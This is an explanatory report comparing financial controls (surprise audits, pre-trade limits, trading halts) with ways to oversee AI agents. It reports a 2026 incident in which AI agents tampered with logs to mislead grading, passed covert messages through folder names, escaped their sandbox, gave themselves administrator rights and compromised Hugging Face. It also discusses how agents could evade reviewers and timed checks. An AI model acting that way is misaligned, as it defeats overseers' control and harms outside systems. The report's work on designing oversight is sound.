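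Surprise audits may also uncover many small thefts that other companies never notice, which would lower the median loss even if large thefts were just as common. But the data do not include frauds that employees never start because they fear a surprise audit. The direction of the result fits the theory, but its size does not show how much a company would gain by adding surprise audits.

### What carries over to AI

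Much of this applies directly to the companies that develop AI models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers when outside evaluators should examine developers' internal systems and practices if they can't do so continuously. It says a predictable schedule may give a developer time to curate documents or influence how staff behave. It suggests combining periodic reviews, reviews after a material change in risk, and unannounced checks at random times.

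Reviews after a change depend on the developer to report the change, and the developer and evaluators may then disagree about whether it calls for a new review. Random visits could help, because evaluators might find a change that the developer had not reported.

The split between scheduled and surprise checks in Varas and colleagues' model seems sensible for AI developers too. Evaluators could test what a new AI model can do on a fixed date, since the developer can do little to change the result overnight. A developer can more easily make sure, just for a day, that staff read weekend alerts or that logging is switched on for every AI agent, so those checks should come as a surprise.

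Surprise checks protect less against the AI agents themselves if the agents act quickly. With one brief check a day, a harm that takes ten minutes has about a 0.7% chance of being under way during the check, whether the time is fixed or random. Random timing still stops an AI agent from waiting until a check has passed, but only if the agent can't find out the time. An overseer should therefore choose and store the check time outside any system that the agents can read.

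Deterrence is even more doubtful, because it works only on an actor that expects to bear the penalty and cares about it. According to METR, the AI agents that risked their own tasks for the group in the July 2026 incident often had little to lose, because they had almost used up their time or believed they had already disqualified themselves. If an agent has nothing left to lose, P is zero and c has to be 1, so the overseer would have to catch it every time.

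An AI agent also gains more from cheating if it cares about other agents that would benefit. Suppose it values each agent's success, including its own, at one unit. If cheating would help 100 agents succeed and the penalty is failure at one task, c has to be at least 100/101, or about 99%, to deter it. At lower values of c, a penalty that affects only a single run is too small. Few agents are likely to weigh the interests of others so exactly, but some of those in the incident reasoned that the benefit to the group justified the sacrifice.

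The same incident contains some evidence in the other direction. One agent abandoned a risky experiment because it judged that the danger to its own task outweighed the benefit. The prospect of failing also influenced many others, who held back their answers because they feared the check that did not exist. But they mostly tried to fool the check, much as people reduced pollution for a day in response to the published calendar. An overseer who relies on deterrence should expect some concealment and test for it.

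Random checks are still useful against an agent that no penalty can deter. If an overseer reviews a random 20% of AI agents' completed runs and recognises misconduct in half of the bad runs it reviews, each bad run has a 10% chance of discovery. After ten bad runs, the chance of having found at least one is about 65%, if the misses are independent. The developer can then fix the weakness, retrain the model or withdraw it before later runs do more harm.

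The people and companies behind an AI agent can also be deterred, and they have much more to lose than a single run. A company that saves $100,000 by leaving its agents unmonitored, and would pay $400,000 if inspectors found out, faces the same choice as the cheater in the first example. To deter it, inspectors who would notice half the time need to visit with a probability of 40%. The penalty has to fall on someone who can change how the agents run, since the Brazilian audits affected politicians and bureaucrats differently. If the company can blame a contractor, or its managers expect to have moved on before a case reaches court, the effective penalty is much smaller than the legal one.

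## Checking actions before they take effect

On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million through about 45 minutes of faulty trading. An inspector in the building would probably not have prevented the loss, since Knight's own senior staff saw unusual positions building up as the market opened but could not find the cause in time. Regulators require brokers to test each order automatically before it reaches an exchange, so that stopping a bad order does not depend on anyone noticing it. Companies can check some of the actions AI agents take in the same way.

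### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to a routine software update. Knight, which accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme starting on 1 August. From 27 July it installed new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the market. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The setting that activated the new code on the other seven servers activated Power Peg on the eighth.

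The servers split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent those out until the order was filled. Power Peg originally counted the shares and stopped when the order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg. When 212 customer orders reached the eighth server, it kept sending new orders for each of them with no stopping point. Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, at nearly 1,500 trades a second. It ended up owning $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owing $3.15 billion of others it had sold without owning them.

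Between 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails containing the error message "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, staff generally didn't read them, and nobody acted on the warning. Once trading began, the technology team tried to fix the problem while the system stayed connected to the market. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which started Power Peg on those as well.

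Knight checked orders at earlier stages but had too few checks at the last point before the market, where this fault occurred. According to the SEC, a control could have compared the orders leaving the servers with those that had come in. Knight also had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were piling up, but the limit could not block an order. The positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic block at $2 million might have stopped the trading almost immediately. Instead, staff watched a screen that did not show the limit and lagged when trading was heavy.

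Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, the SEC's first under a rule that already required brokers to block such orders (SEC, 2013).

### What brokers have to check

That rule, the SEC's Rule 15c3-5, dates from November 2010 and covers brokers and dealers with direct access to a market. Their controls must block orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit for a customer or for the whole firm. They must also block likely mistakes, such as duplicates and orders with an abnormal price or size. The Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) adds that the controls must keep out unauthorised users and orders for securities that the broker or customer may not trade. With limited exceptions, the controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a customer can't raise its own limit.

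The EU's equivalent is *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, which the UK has kept in its own law. It requires price collars, which block orders outside a set price range, and maximum values and volumes for single orders. It also limits how many messages a firm can send to an exchange. If a program repeats a strategy too often, the system must disable it until a designated employee turns it back on. Every order counts towards the limits as soon as the firm sends it, whereas Knight's position limits did not count orders that were still waiting to trade.

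Suppose a fund's program asks its broker to buy 10,000 shares at $50 each, the current market price. The order would go through roughly these checks.

| Check | What it compares | A mistake it can stop | A mistake it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | The trader and the share with a list of what the firm allows | An order from someone without authority | Any mistake by an authorised trader |
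| Price collar | The order's price with the market price | An offer of $500 a share | An order for 1 million shares at $50 |
| Maximum value and volume | The order's size with a fixed limit | An order for 1 million shares | A hundred separate orders for 10,000 shares |
| Message limit | The number of recent messages with a fixed limit | A program stuck in a fast loop | A single bad order |
| Duplicate check | The order with those already sent | A second copy of the same order | An order that the fund entered wrongly the first time |
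| Capital threshold | The order and existing positions with a limit for the customer or firm | A long run of purchases that each look normal | A mistake too small to reach the limit |

No check in the table can show whether the fund wanted to buy the shares. If the program bought 10,000 shares when it should have sold them, the order would probably pass every check.

The table also suggests why Knight needed several checks. Its faulty orders came from an authorised firm and may well have looked ordinary individually. Knight had a price limit, but it did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, as the 212 orders had. A duplicate check or a capital threshold would have helped much more, because the problem was the number of orders.

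RTS 6 also requires firms to monitor their trading in real time, with alerts no more than five seconds after a problem occurs. For suspected market manipulation, surveillance systems have until the start of the next trading day to produce alerts, or the end of that day if the process is partly manual. A program can instantly compare an order's size with a limit, but to recognise manipulation, someone usually has to look at many orders together and consider why a trader placed them.

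### Citigroup's $444 billion typing error

Ten years after Knight's loss, Citigroup had many of these checks in London. They stopped most of a huge mistake, but the rest was large enough to lower share prices across Europe. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) traces the error from one check to the next.

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a public holiday in the UK, a trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of their value, which created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion. A price feed was down, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed the basket's value as −58,000,000, and the trader, who expected to see 58 million, carried on.

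A window then opened with 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Some were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, and they cancelled the affected orders. Most were soft blocks, which a trader can override, and the trader dismissed them all with one click. A last window gave the basket's remaining value as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

| Stage | Orders | Value |
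|---|---|---|
| Basket that the trader entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Cancelled by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after they began to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade when the trader cancelled the basket | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The trading system was spreading the orders over the day, so it had sold only $1.4 billion of shares when the trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the rest, almost 14 minutes after trading started. Citigroup lost $48 million. An index of European shares outside the UK fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes.

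Automatic controls had therefore stopped about 94% of the basket by value, but the hard limits were far too loose. An average order in the intended basket was worth about $166,000, while the hard limit for a single order was $2 billion, about 12,000 times as much. The basket as a whole had no hard limit. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a limit since 2013, and by 2022 it was set at $4 billion. The FCA concluded that the same control in London would have prevented the incident.

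Another control suspended an order if the share's price had moved too far since the order arrived. Citigroup raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and then did not review it for more than two years. At 15%, the control suspended only eight orders.

Fast alerts did not help either. The system produced 284 alerts about unusually large orders within about six seconds. The team that normally watched for them was on leave, and the desk covering for it, which was busy answering clients' questions about why the market had dropped, did not escalate them. A second monitoring team's system filtered out all but eight of the alerts, and the team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the basket.

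The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million. The PRA, the UK's bank regulator, fined it another £33.9 million in its *Final Notice* (2024). The PRA's fine covered failings between April 2018 and May 2022, according to The Trade's *Trader’s error sees Citigroup Global Markets face £61 million penalty*. The weaknesses that allowed the harm had therefore existed for years, although the harm itself took minutes.

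Citigroup has since added a $4 billion hard limit on baskets in London and cut the limit for single orders to $250 million. These changes would stop a repeat of the same error but would do less to stop a smaller one. If a trader typed an extra zero and created a $580 million basket, it would pass the new basket limit, and its orders would average less than $2 million each, far below the single-order limit. The main protection would be the warning that appears for baskets above $100 million, which a trader can dismiss. A hard limit has to be above the largest order anyone might legitimately place, so it can't catch a mistaken order that is below the limit but too large for that day's work.

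### How well firms run these checks now

Most trading firms now have the required checks, but some maintain them better than others. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) looked at ten firms that trade with their own money and found adequate pre-trade controls at all of them. Many placed the controls at their own gateway, so an order that broke a limit could not leave the firm's systems. In some firms, however, nobody was clearly responsible for the controls, and some compliance staff understood them poorly.

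The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) from ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, is less positive. It draws on a 2024 review that followed a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets. Most firms had pre-trade controls, but their practices often diverged and were "not always robust". ESMA also warns that a series of small adjustments can add up to a major change that nobody has tested. According to *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, a summary by the law firm CMS, firms should set their limits from data and keep statistics on how often each one triggers. A limit that never triggers may be too loose, as Citigroup's were, and people learn to ignore one that triggers all day.

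Temporary changes are a known weakness in the United States too. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, recommends in *Market Access* that firms make sure limits return to their old values after a temporary adjustment. It also criticises firms that rely on a vendor's controls without understanding how they work.

### Spending limits and permissions for AI agents

Some of these checks would work for AI agents with little change. The agent with the clerk's job could send fifty false invoices for $2,000 each in one afternoon. A limit of $5,000 per payment would let them all through, but a limit of $10,000 a day on payments to new suppliers would stop the agent after the fifth, regardless of its reasons or speed.

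A company that runs many agents needs a limit on all of them together as well as on each one, much as Rule 15c3-5 requires a limit for the whole firm. A hundred agents with a daily limit of $10,000 each could pay out $1 million in a day. In the July 2026 incident, the agents posted only about 60 messages and files each over about five days, so a limit on their combined use of the software service could have triggered even if a message limit for each agent never did.

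A limit for each agent also works only if the check can identify which agent is acting. OpenAI had given many of its research agents one login for the service that they turned into a message board. In a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body, JPMorgan Chase recommends that firms make sure they can trace each action to the agent that took it. RTS 6 requires a firm to know which program, trader or client is responsible for every order.

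An essay published by O'Reilly, a technology publisher, suggests requiring human approval before a trading agent places more than ten orders an hour. This kind of rule is sensible because the agent can do routine work without delay, and a person has to look only when the pace is unusual. The right limit depends on the work, and a company could set it from records of what its agents normally do, as trading firms are supposed to.

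RTS 6 also requires firms to set limits on a new trading program before they first use it, including how many securities it can trade and how large its positions can grow. A company could start an AI agent with access to one folder or a budget of $100 and widen these limits as it gains experience. It would have to reconsider the limits whenever it changed the underlying model. ESMA treats retraining a machine-learning component as a reason to consider testing a trading program again.

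### A second model that reviews risky actions

Fixed limits can't be used to judge most of what an agent does on a command line, so OpenAI's coding product, Codex, has an "auto-review" mode. When an agent requests an action that needs elevated permissions, a second AI model examines the request before the action runs. It can block the action or ask the user to confirm it.

Auto-review was not running during the July 2026 tests. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI later tried it on records of some of the runs and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. This is encouraging because an attack needs many steps. If a reviewer catches 80% of dangerous actions and its misses are independent, an agent that needs to take five such actions has only a 0.03% chance of getting them all past the reviewer.

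But a blocked agent may try again. If it tries the same step in ten different ways, each with a 20% chance of passing, the chance that at least one gets through is 89%. The agents in July kept trying in this way. You can't tell from a record of past actions what an agent would have done after a block. The reviewer should therefore judge each attempt and also count the failed ones, and a company could suspend an agent after the second or third failure.

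OpenAI has not said how many runs it tested or how often auto-review flags harmless actions. Like OpenAI's replay of its new monitors, the experiment used a known incident and left out how people would have responded. When auto-review needs a user to confirm an action, there may be no one available in a test that runs more than a thousand agents through a weekend.

An agent may also try to deceive the reviewer. A $10,000 limit applies whatever the agent writes, but a reviewing model reads text that the agent may have written to influence it. During the July tests, some agents tried to mislead the automated scoring by tampering with their message logs or printing text designed to confuse it. OpenAI observed attempts to manipulate the record of the agents' tool use, but found that none of them affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. A reviewer should get its evidence from logs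 that the agent cannot edit and give little weight to the agent's own explanation.

It also helps if agents attempt fewer dangerous actions. In another preliminary experiment, OpenAI ran its cybersecurity test with the instructions and supporting software it uses in Codex. The agents' tendency to compromise systems outside the task could fall to less than 1% of its level with the simpler instructions used for research models. That reduction is larger than many checks could achieve, but unlike a hard limit, it depends on the agent following instructions.

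### Where the comparison with trading breaks down

An order to buy shares has a price and a size, and a regulator can require a limit on both. Many of an agent's actions have no comparable number, or have one that is a poor measure of the danger.

| Agent's action | What a fixed rule can limit | What depends on context |
|---|---|---|
| Paying an invoice | The amount, the supplier and the day's total | Whether the supplier delivered anything |
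| Deleting files | The folder and the number of files | Whether anyone still needs them |
| Sending an email | The recipients and the number per hour | Whether the text misleads someone or gives away a secret |
| Running a command | Which programs and websites it can reach | What the agent will do with the result |

In the July incident, for example, after OpenAI had rebuilt its software service, agents passed messages to one another by creating folders with the messages in their names. A rule could have banned new folders or limited the length of their names, but someone would have had to think of this trick beforehand. A reviewer who saw one odd folder name might also have taken it for a harmless note. On Hugging Face, an agent published a dataset, a normal use of the platform, but built the file so that Hugging Face's server would reveal internal data when processing it.

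Even a reviewer who understands the context may not be able to tell an acceptable shortcut from cheating. OpenAI points out that people often want an intelligent agent to take shortcuts, which makes it hard to separate them from cheating during training. If a company asks an agent to cut its computing bill and the agent deletes a database, the company's reaction may depend on whether anyone was using it.

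The comparison also oversimplifies trading, where some checks happen after the trade. Regulators accept next-day alerts for market manipulation, which also depends on context, perhaps because they can punish the trader later and a court can order compensation. A company could accept the same delay for an agent that writes slightly misleading advertisements, but not for one that might publish customers' passwords, because nobody can make those secret again.

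A broker's orders also leave in a standard format through a few gateways, so the broker can put a check at each one. But an agent with a browser and a command line can reach the outside world by many routes, including some that its developer doesn't know about. OpenAI had routed its agents' requests for software through an internal service so that they would not need the internet, and the agents exploited weaknesses in that service to get online. By late June some of them had also given themselves administrator rights on it. A check placed on that service would have been under the agents' control, whereas Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers to have exclusive control of their checks.

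The Knight and Citigroup cases were also accidents. Knight's software wasn't searching for gaps in the limits, and Citigroup's trader meant to place an ordinary order. Checks designed for accidents may be much weaker against an agent that keeps testing them. The comparison therefore works best for actions that a company can count or price and that must pass through a gateway the agent can't alter. For other actions, a company can reduce the need for judgement by removing access. For example, an agent that only summarises customer complaints doesn't need permission to delete them.

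### Delay and approval without reading

Short delays to honest work can add up. If a second model takes two seconds to review each action, an agent that takes 500 actions in a task will finish almost 17 minutes later. Reviewing only the riskiest 5% would cut the delay to 50 seconds, if a simple rule can identify them.

People are far slower. If agents make two requests a second and a person needs 30 seconds to judge each one, the company would need 60 people reviewing without a break. Reviewing just one request in a hundred would still take more than half of one person's time. The hackers who used Claude in 2025 stepped in only at a few points, mainly before the agents moved on to a new stage. A company could likewise require a person's approval before an agent first uses a password or sends data outside, but not for each command in between.

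Approval also does little to prevent harm if the person doesn't read the request. Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, ten of them harmful, and a reviewing model sends a person 80% of the harmful actions and 1% of the harmless ones. That person would get about 1,000 harmless requests a day and eight harmful ones. After approving a hundred harmless requests in a row, they may well approve the next without looking, much as Citigroup's trader dismissed hundreds of warnings at once.

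Fewer and clearer warnings would help. A single warning that the basket was worth 7,600 times the intended amount might have stopped the trader, but the software had no record of the intended amount. A company could ask for that amount in advance. If an employee tells an agent to spend about $500 on a flight, the payment system can block a $5,000 ticket even if the agent's usual limit is $10,000.

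The person who approves an exception should also not be the person who wants it. Under RTS 6, a firm can override a block on an order only for that specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management department has to verify the override, and a designated person has to authorise it. This process is too slow for hundreds of requests a day, but it suits the few that would break a hard limit. For AI agents, the employee waiting for a task to finish is probably the wrong person to approve a risky shortcut, and another agent working on the same task would be worse.

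## Stopping or slowing a system automatically

Some harmful orders will pass every check, as many of Citigroup's did, and others do damage only in combination. Financial exchanges therefore also use automatic halts, which stop trading without waiting for a person. The best-known halt came during the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 and lasted five seconds.

### Five seconds in the Flash Crash

*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by the US futures and securities regulators, the CFTC and SEC, describes a large sale by a mutual fund company that wanted to protect itself against falling share prices. At 2:32 p.m. the company set a program to sell 75,000 E-mini futures, worth about $4.1 billion. The value of these contracts follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The program aimed to make up 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price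 or time. It finished in 20 minutes, whereas the company had once taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts partly by hand.

High-frequency traders probably bought many of the first contracts and soon began to sell them. They also traded heavily with one another. This raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster. The price fell about 3% in four minutes. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, the high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more, because they were mostly passing the same contracts back and forth. Orders to buy had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning, and the price dropped another 1.7%.

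At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software paused E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to recover. The fund's program had sold only about 35,000 contracts by then. It sold the other 40,000 by about 2:51, while prices were rising fast. (The regulators published this account more than four years before police arrested Navinder Sarao, so it does not name him.)

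The market could evidently absorb large sales as long as enough buyers were present, and the pause gave them time to come back. According to the IFM, an educational organisation for the financial industry, traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause but could not complete a trade. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash* that fast traders profit by taking the last contracts available at a good price before slower traders can react, which pushes the price further in the same direction. A pause removes the advantage of being first. Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders made the crash worse but did not cause it, and they recommend more short pauses, each followed by a coordinated reopening.

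The recovery began so soon after the pause that the pause probably helped. But the price may already have been low enough to attract buyers, and there is no way to test what would have happened without the pause. Five seconds is hardly enough for a person to read the screen but a very long time for a trading program, so the pause may have helped mainly by letting other programs respond.

This limits how far the example applies to AI agents. A pause works only if something useful happens during it, and in 2010 buyers placed orders during the pause. If a company pauses an AI agent for five seconds in the middle of an attack, the agent will probably carry on where it left off once released. Someone has to use the pause to find out what the agent is doing, which takes minutes or hours.

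### What the pause did not prevent

The E-mini had already lost more than 5% in four and a half minutes when the pause began. Individual shares then collapsed separately, partly because of other automatic halts. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to stop when prices moved too far, so that staff could check whether the data were wrong or something terrible had happened. Each halt was sensible for the firm that used it, but these firms normally did much of the buying, and a significant number stayed out of the market.

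People who had placed orders to sell at any price then found almost no one to buy. Some shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000, because dealers who were required to quote prices had posted absurd ones that they never expected anyone to accept. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at least 60% away from the securities' 2:40 prices. The exchanges cancelled those trades after the market closed.

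### How trading halts work now

US regulators responded with halts for single shares. The first version stopped trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. Price bands later replaced it. If a share has averaged $50 over the past five minutes and the band is 5%, nobody can trade it below $47.50 or above $52.50. The band moves with the average, so a share can still lose half its value over a day of steady selling, but it can't fall from $50 to a penny in a second.

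A market-wide circuit breaker stops trading in all shares when an index falls too far below the previous day's close. The table gives the US market-wide rules from Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* and the rules for single shares in the United States and Tokyo from Kasahara and Yamada's *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses* (2026).

| Halt | Trigger | Length |
|---|---|---|
| US price band, for one share | A price outside a band, typically 5% either side of the five-minute average | Five minutes |
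| US circuit breaker, for the whole market | A 7% fall in the S&P 500, and again a 13% fall | 15 minutes each time |
| US circuit breaker, for the whole market | A 20% fall | The rest of the day |
| Tokyo price limit, for one share | A price too many yen from the last trade, typically 1.5–3% | Until orders match within the range, which widens every three minutes |

None of the market-wide circuit breakers in force in 2010 triggered during the Flash Crash. At the lowest point, the main indices were down 9–10% from the day before, so the current 7% threshold would probably have stopped the market before the worst trades in individual shares.

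### More than a thousand halts in one day

The new trading halts worked badly on 24 August 2015. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports 1,278 halts that day, 1,058 of them in just 327 exchange-traded products, most of which are funds that hold many shares and trade like a share themselves. Those 327 products averaged more than three halts each, while four-fifths of all exchange-traded products had none.

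Delayed openings were part of the problem. The New York Stock Exchange opens trading partly by hand on volatile days, and five minutes after trading began, only 38% of its S&P 500 stocks had opened, according to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015). Traders could not easily tell what the shares inside funds were worth, so the funds' prices fell and triggered halts. Delayed openings can't be the whole explanation, because the price of a large fund that held Nasdaq shares also swung wildly, even though those shares had opened on time.

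The delays probably also kept the market-wide breaker from triggering at its 7% threshold. A fund that tracks the S&P 500 fell 7.8% that morning, but the official index fell only 5.2% because it used Friday's closing prices for companies whose shares had not yet opened in New York. The price bands also failed to halt trading in some shares that fell sharply. Six of the 41 largest companies dropped more than 20% soon after opening, and only one of those shares had a halt.

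An automatic halt for AI agents can fail in the same way if it relies on stale data. If an agent's logs stop arriving, a program that counts suspicious actions will count none. The overseer should treat missing data as a reason to pause the agent, even though this means a false halt whenever a logging server breaks down.

### The rush to sell before a halt

Investors who still hold shares when a market-wide halt begins can't sell them for at least 15 minutes. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models what happens when investors see such a halt coming. Some sell early to avoid getting stuck. This pushes the price closer to the threshold that triggers the halt, which gives others a reason to sell. Economists call this the "magnet effect".

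Data on E-mini trading from 2013 to 2020 fit the model. As the market approached its circuit breaker, prices swung more and trading increased. This supports the model less than it seems to, because prices tend to swing more when investors are frightened, with or without a breaker. Chen and colleagues also find that a breaker can leave investors better or worse off overall. It does more good when people are speculating irrationally and more harm when they have sound reasons to trade.

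China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016 with a threshold of only 5%. It triggered on two of its first four days, and the authorities quickly abolished it. The breaker's effects can be hard to separate from turmoil that would have happened anyway, but *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to stabilise the market and contributed to volatility.

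The best evidence in favour of halts comes from Tokyo, where Kasahara and Yamada studied the 500 most valuable listed firms from 2014 to 2021. Trading pauses when a share is already in trouble, so simply comparing paused shares with the others would be misleading. But Tokyo sets its price limits in yen. A limit of 30 yen, for example, is 3% of a 1,000-yen share's price but only 2% of a 1,500-yen share's. The same bad news can therefore pause one share and not the other, largely by accident.

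Kasahara and Yamada found that pauses reduced volatility afterwards, because traders used the time to place orders against the price move. The benefit was smaller for volatile shares that had recently lost value, especially when the whole market was falling, which is when a halt matters most. Most of the pauses came at the morning opening rather than during a sudden afternoon crash. An earlier study of Nasdaq by Hautsch and Horvath found more volatility after pauses, but it compared them with price moves from before the rule existed, and the market may have changed in other ways between the two periods.

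Hui Chen recommends setting thresholds well outside normal movements and looking for direct signs that trading has become disorderly, according to Vereckey. He saw no obvious signs of disorder in March 2020, when the US circuit breaker triggered four times in ten days. A company could likewise halt an AI agent for opening passwords it doesn't need, instead of halting every agent that reaches a certain number of actions. It is unclear whether AI agents would rush to finish before a halt as investors do, but the company can reduce the risk by not letting them see how close they are to one.

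### Slowing the system to suit its overseers

Exchanges could slow trading all the time instead of letting it run at full speed until a halt. They usually process orders one by one as they arrive, so a trader who reacts a thousandth of a second sooner gets the better price. The economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim argued in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015) that this makes traders spend money on speed that benefits nobody else.

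"The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race" examines moments when the price of E-minis and the price of a fund tracking the same index briefly drifted apart, so that a fast trader could buy one, sell the other and make an almost certain profit. As competition made traders faster, the median opportunity shrank from 97 thousandths of a second in 2005 to seven in 2011, but the typical profit from each hardly changed.

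They propose frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange collects orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then completes all possible trades at the single price where supply meets demand. Being a thousandth of a second faster then helps only if news arrives in the last thousandth of a second before an auction, which happens 1% of the time. The rest of the time, traders have to compete by offering a better price.

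A tenth of a second is far too short for a person to review anything. Budish and colleagues designed the auctions to end a wasteful race, not to help overseers. The auctions might have dampened the trading among fast traders in 2010, but the fund's program could still have sold a great deal in a few minutes. A company that runs its own AI agents can choose a much longer interval.

Suppose the AI agent with the clerk's job can enter invoices at any speed, but the company holds every payment for 25 hours before sending it. A reviewer who checks once a day and needs up to an hour to block a payment will then see each one in time to stop it. More generally, the hold has to be at least as long as the time between checks plus the response time. A daily review can then prevent a harm that would otherwise take minutes, provided the reviewer recognises it.

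Holding every action would make most agents useless, so the company should hold only actions that have an outside effect or that nobody can undo, such as payments and publications. It can make some permanent actions reversible for a while, for example by moving deleted files to a folder that empties after a day. But delaying outgoing messages can't undo what an agent has already learned, so to keep a password from an agent, the company has to stop the agent from reading it.

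### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

After the July 2026 incident, OpenAI set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes when a monitor finds worrying behaviour. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour, and that person can end the run. If the teams responsible can't confirm within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In August it was working on software that would end a test automatically if the people paged did not answer within a short period.

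An agent could therefore keep working for about an hour after the monitor detects it, even if staff meet both targets. At the average pace of the attack on Hugging Face, agents would take about 160 actions in that time. Whether an hour is short enough depends on the harm.

| Event | Time available | Is an hour short enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' return to the internet until the compromise of Hugging Face | About 77 hours | Yes |
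| First loss of Hugging Face's internal data until the first hostile command on its servers | 11½ hours | Yes |
| OpenAI's alert on 19 July until agents were reading 956 secrets | 2 hours 40 minutes | Yes |
| Knight Capital's faulty trading | About 45 minutes | No |
| An agent's warning to other agents until its risky step | About 40 seconds | No |

The first three answers assume that the monitor recognises the problem at once and that staff follow the rule. California alleges that in September, when OpenAI had already published the rule, a training run continued for two hours after the company detected that the model had reached the internet. If so, either staff missed the target or they did not think the rule applied.

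Until the rule is automated, it also depends on a person being awake and willing to act. Automatic termination would help most at weekends, when a page is most likely to go unanswered. It would not help if someone answers and makes the wrong decision.

### Stop or continue by default

The more important change is that, under the new rule, anyone who wants to continue a run after a serious alert has to show that the alert is false. On 27 June, when on-call staff advised that a run need not stop, the default was to continue unless someone had a convincing reason to stop it. A rule like the new one might have forced an earlier decision at Silicon Valley Bank, where supervisors kept gathering evidence while the bank got weaker.

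The staff on 27 June could not have shown that the alert was false, because they had already confirmed that agents were probing the network. If the alert had counted as serious enough, a strict reading of the rule would have required a pause. But the staff might have argued that the alert still counted as false because the activity, though real, was normal for a hacking test. If that argument were accepted, the rule might have changed nothing that day, so an overseer should say in advance whether an alert about real but supposedly expected behaviour counts as false.

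The right default also depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose a false halt costs C and letting real misconduct continue costs L. If p is the chance that the alert is real, stopping is better when:

p > C/(C + L)

If pausing an internal test costs $10,000 and the harm would cost $1 million, the overseer should pause whenever the alert has more than about a 1% chance of being real. If the agents run a service that would also cost $1 million to interrupt, the chance has to exceed 50%. OpenAI's new default therefore makes sense for tests, where delay costs little, but would be harder to justify for an AI agent that dispatches ambulances.

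The formula also gives the overseer a reason to make halts less disruptive, because it is then reasonable to act on much weaker evidence. If a company can save an agent's work and resume it later, a false halt delays the run by an hour instead of ruining it. The company can also cut off the agent's internet access while letting it continue with local work.

Even when the default is to stop the system after an alert, staff can become less likely to do so as they get used to false alerts, especially if a pause would delay their own project. The overseer can check for this by having someone outside the project review a sample of the alerts that staff dismissed.

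### Market-wide kill switches

Stopping one company's agents can't deal with a danger that comes from many companies at once. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned in her speech *Agents of change* (30 June 2026) that AI trading agents could amplify market swings if they respond alike to the same events. She asked whether markets need something like circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading if faulty AI models cause a meltdown.

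This was a research question, not a proposal. The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to simulate how such agents behave together. Breeden noted that trading firms, for now, mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. But she thought it "unlikely to be realistic" to rely on a person to oversee every action an agent takes.

The evidence from trading suggests two problems for the simulations to examine. A switch that stopped only AI traders could remove buyers as well as sellers, much as the firms' own halts did in 2010. If many agents run on the same model, they may all expect the halt at the same moment and sell just before it, which could make the magnet effect stronger than it is among people.

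### The AI Kill Switch Act

In the US House of Representatives, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face incident. The bill would give the government the power to shut down AI models. On 26 November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the new members take their seats in January.

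The bill would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop running a model, cut off its users or suspend particular accounts. It would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop and that earned the company at least $500 million in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to use these powers after an incident such as a loss of control, or unintended model behaviour that kills at least ten people. A company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

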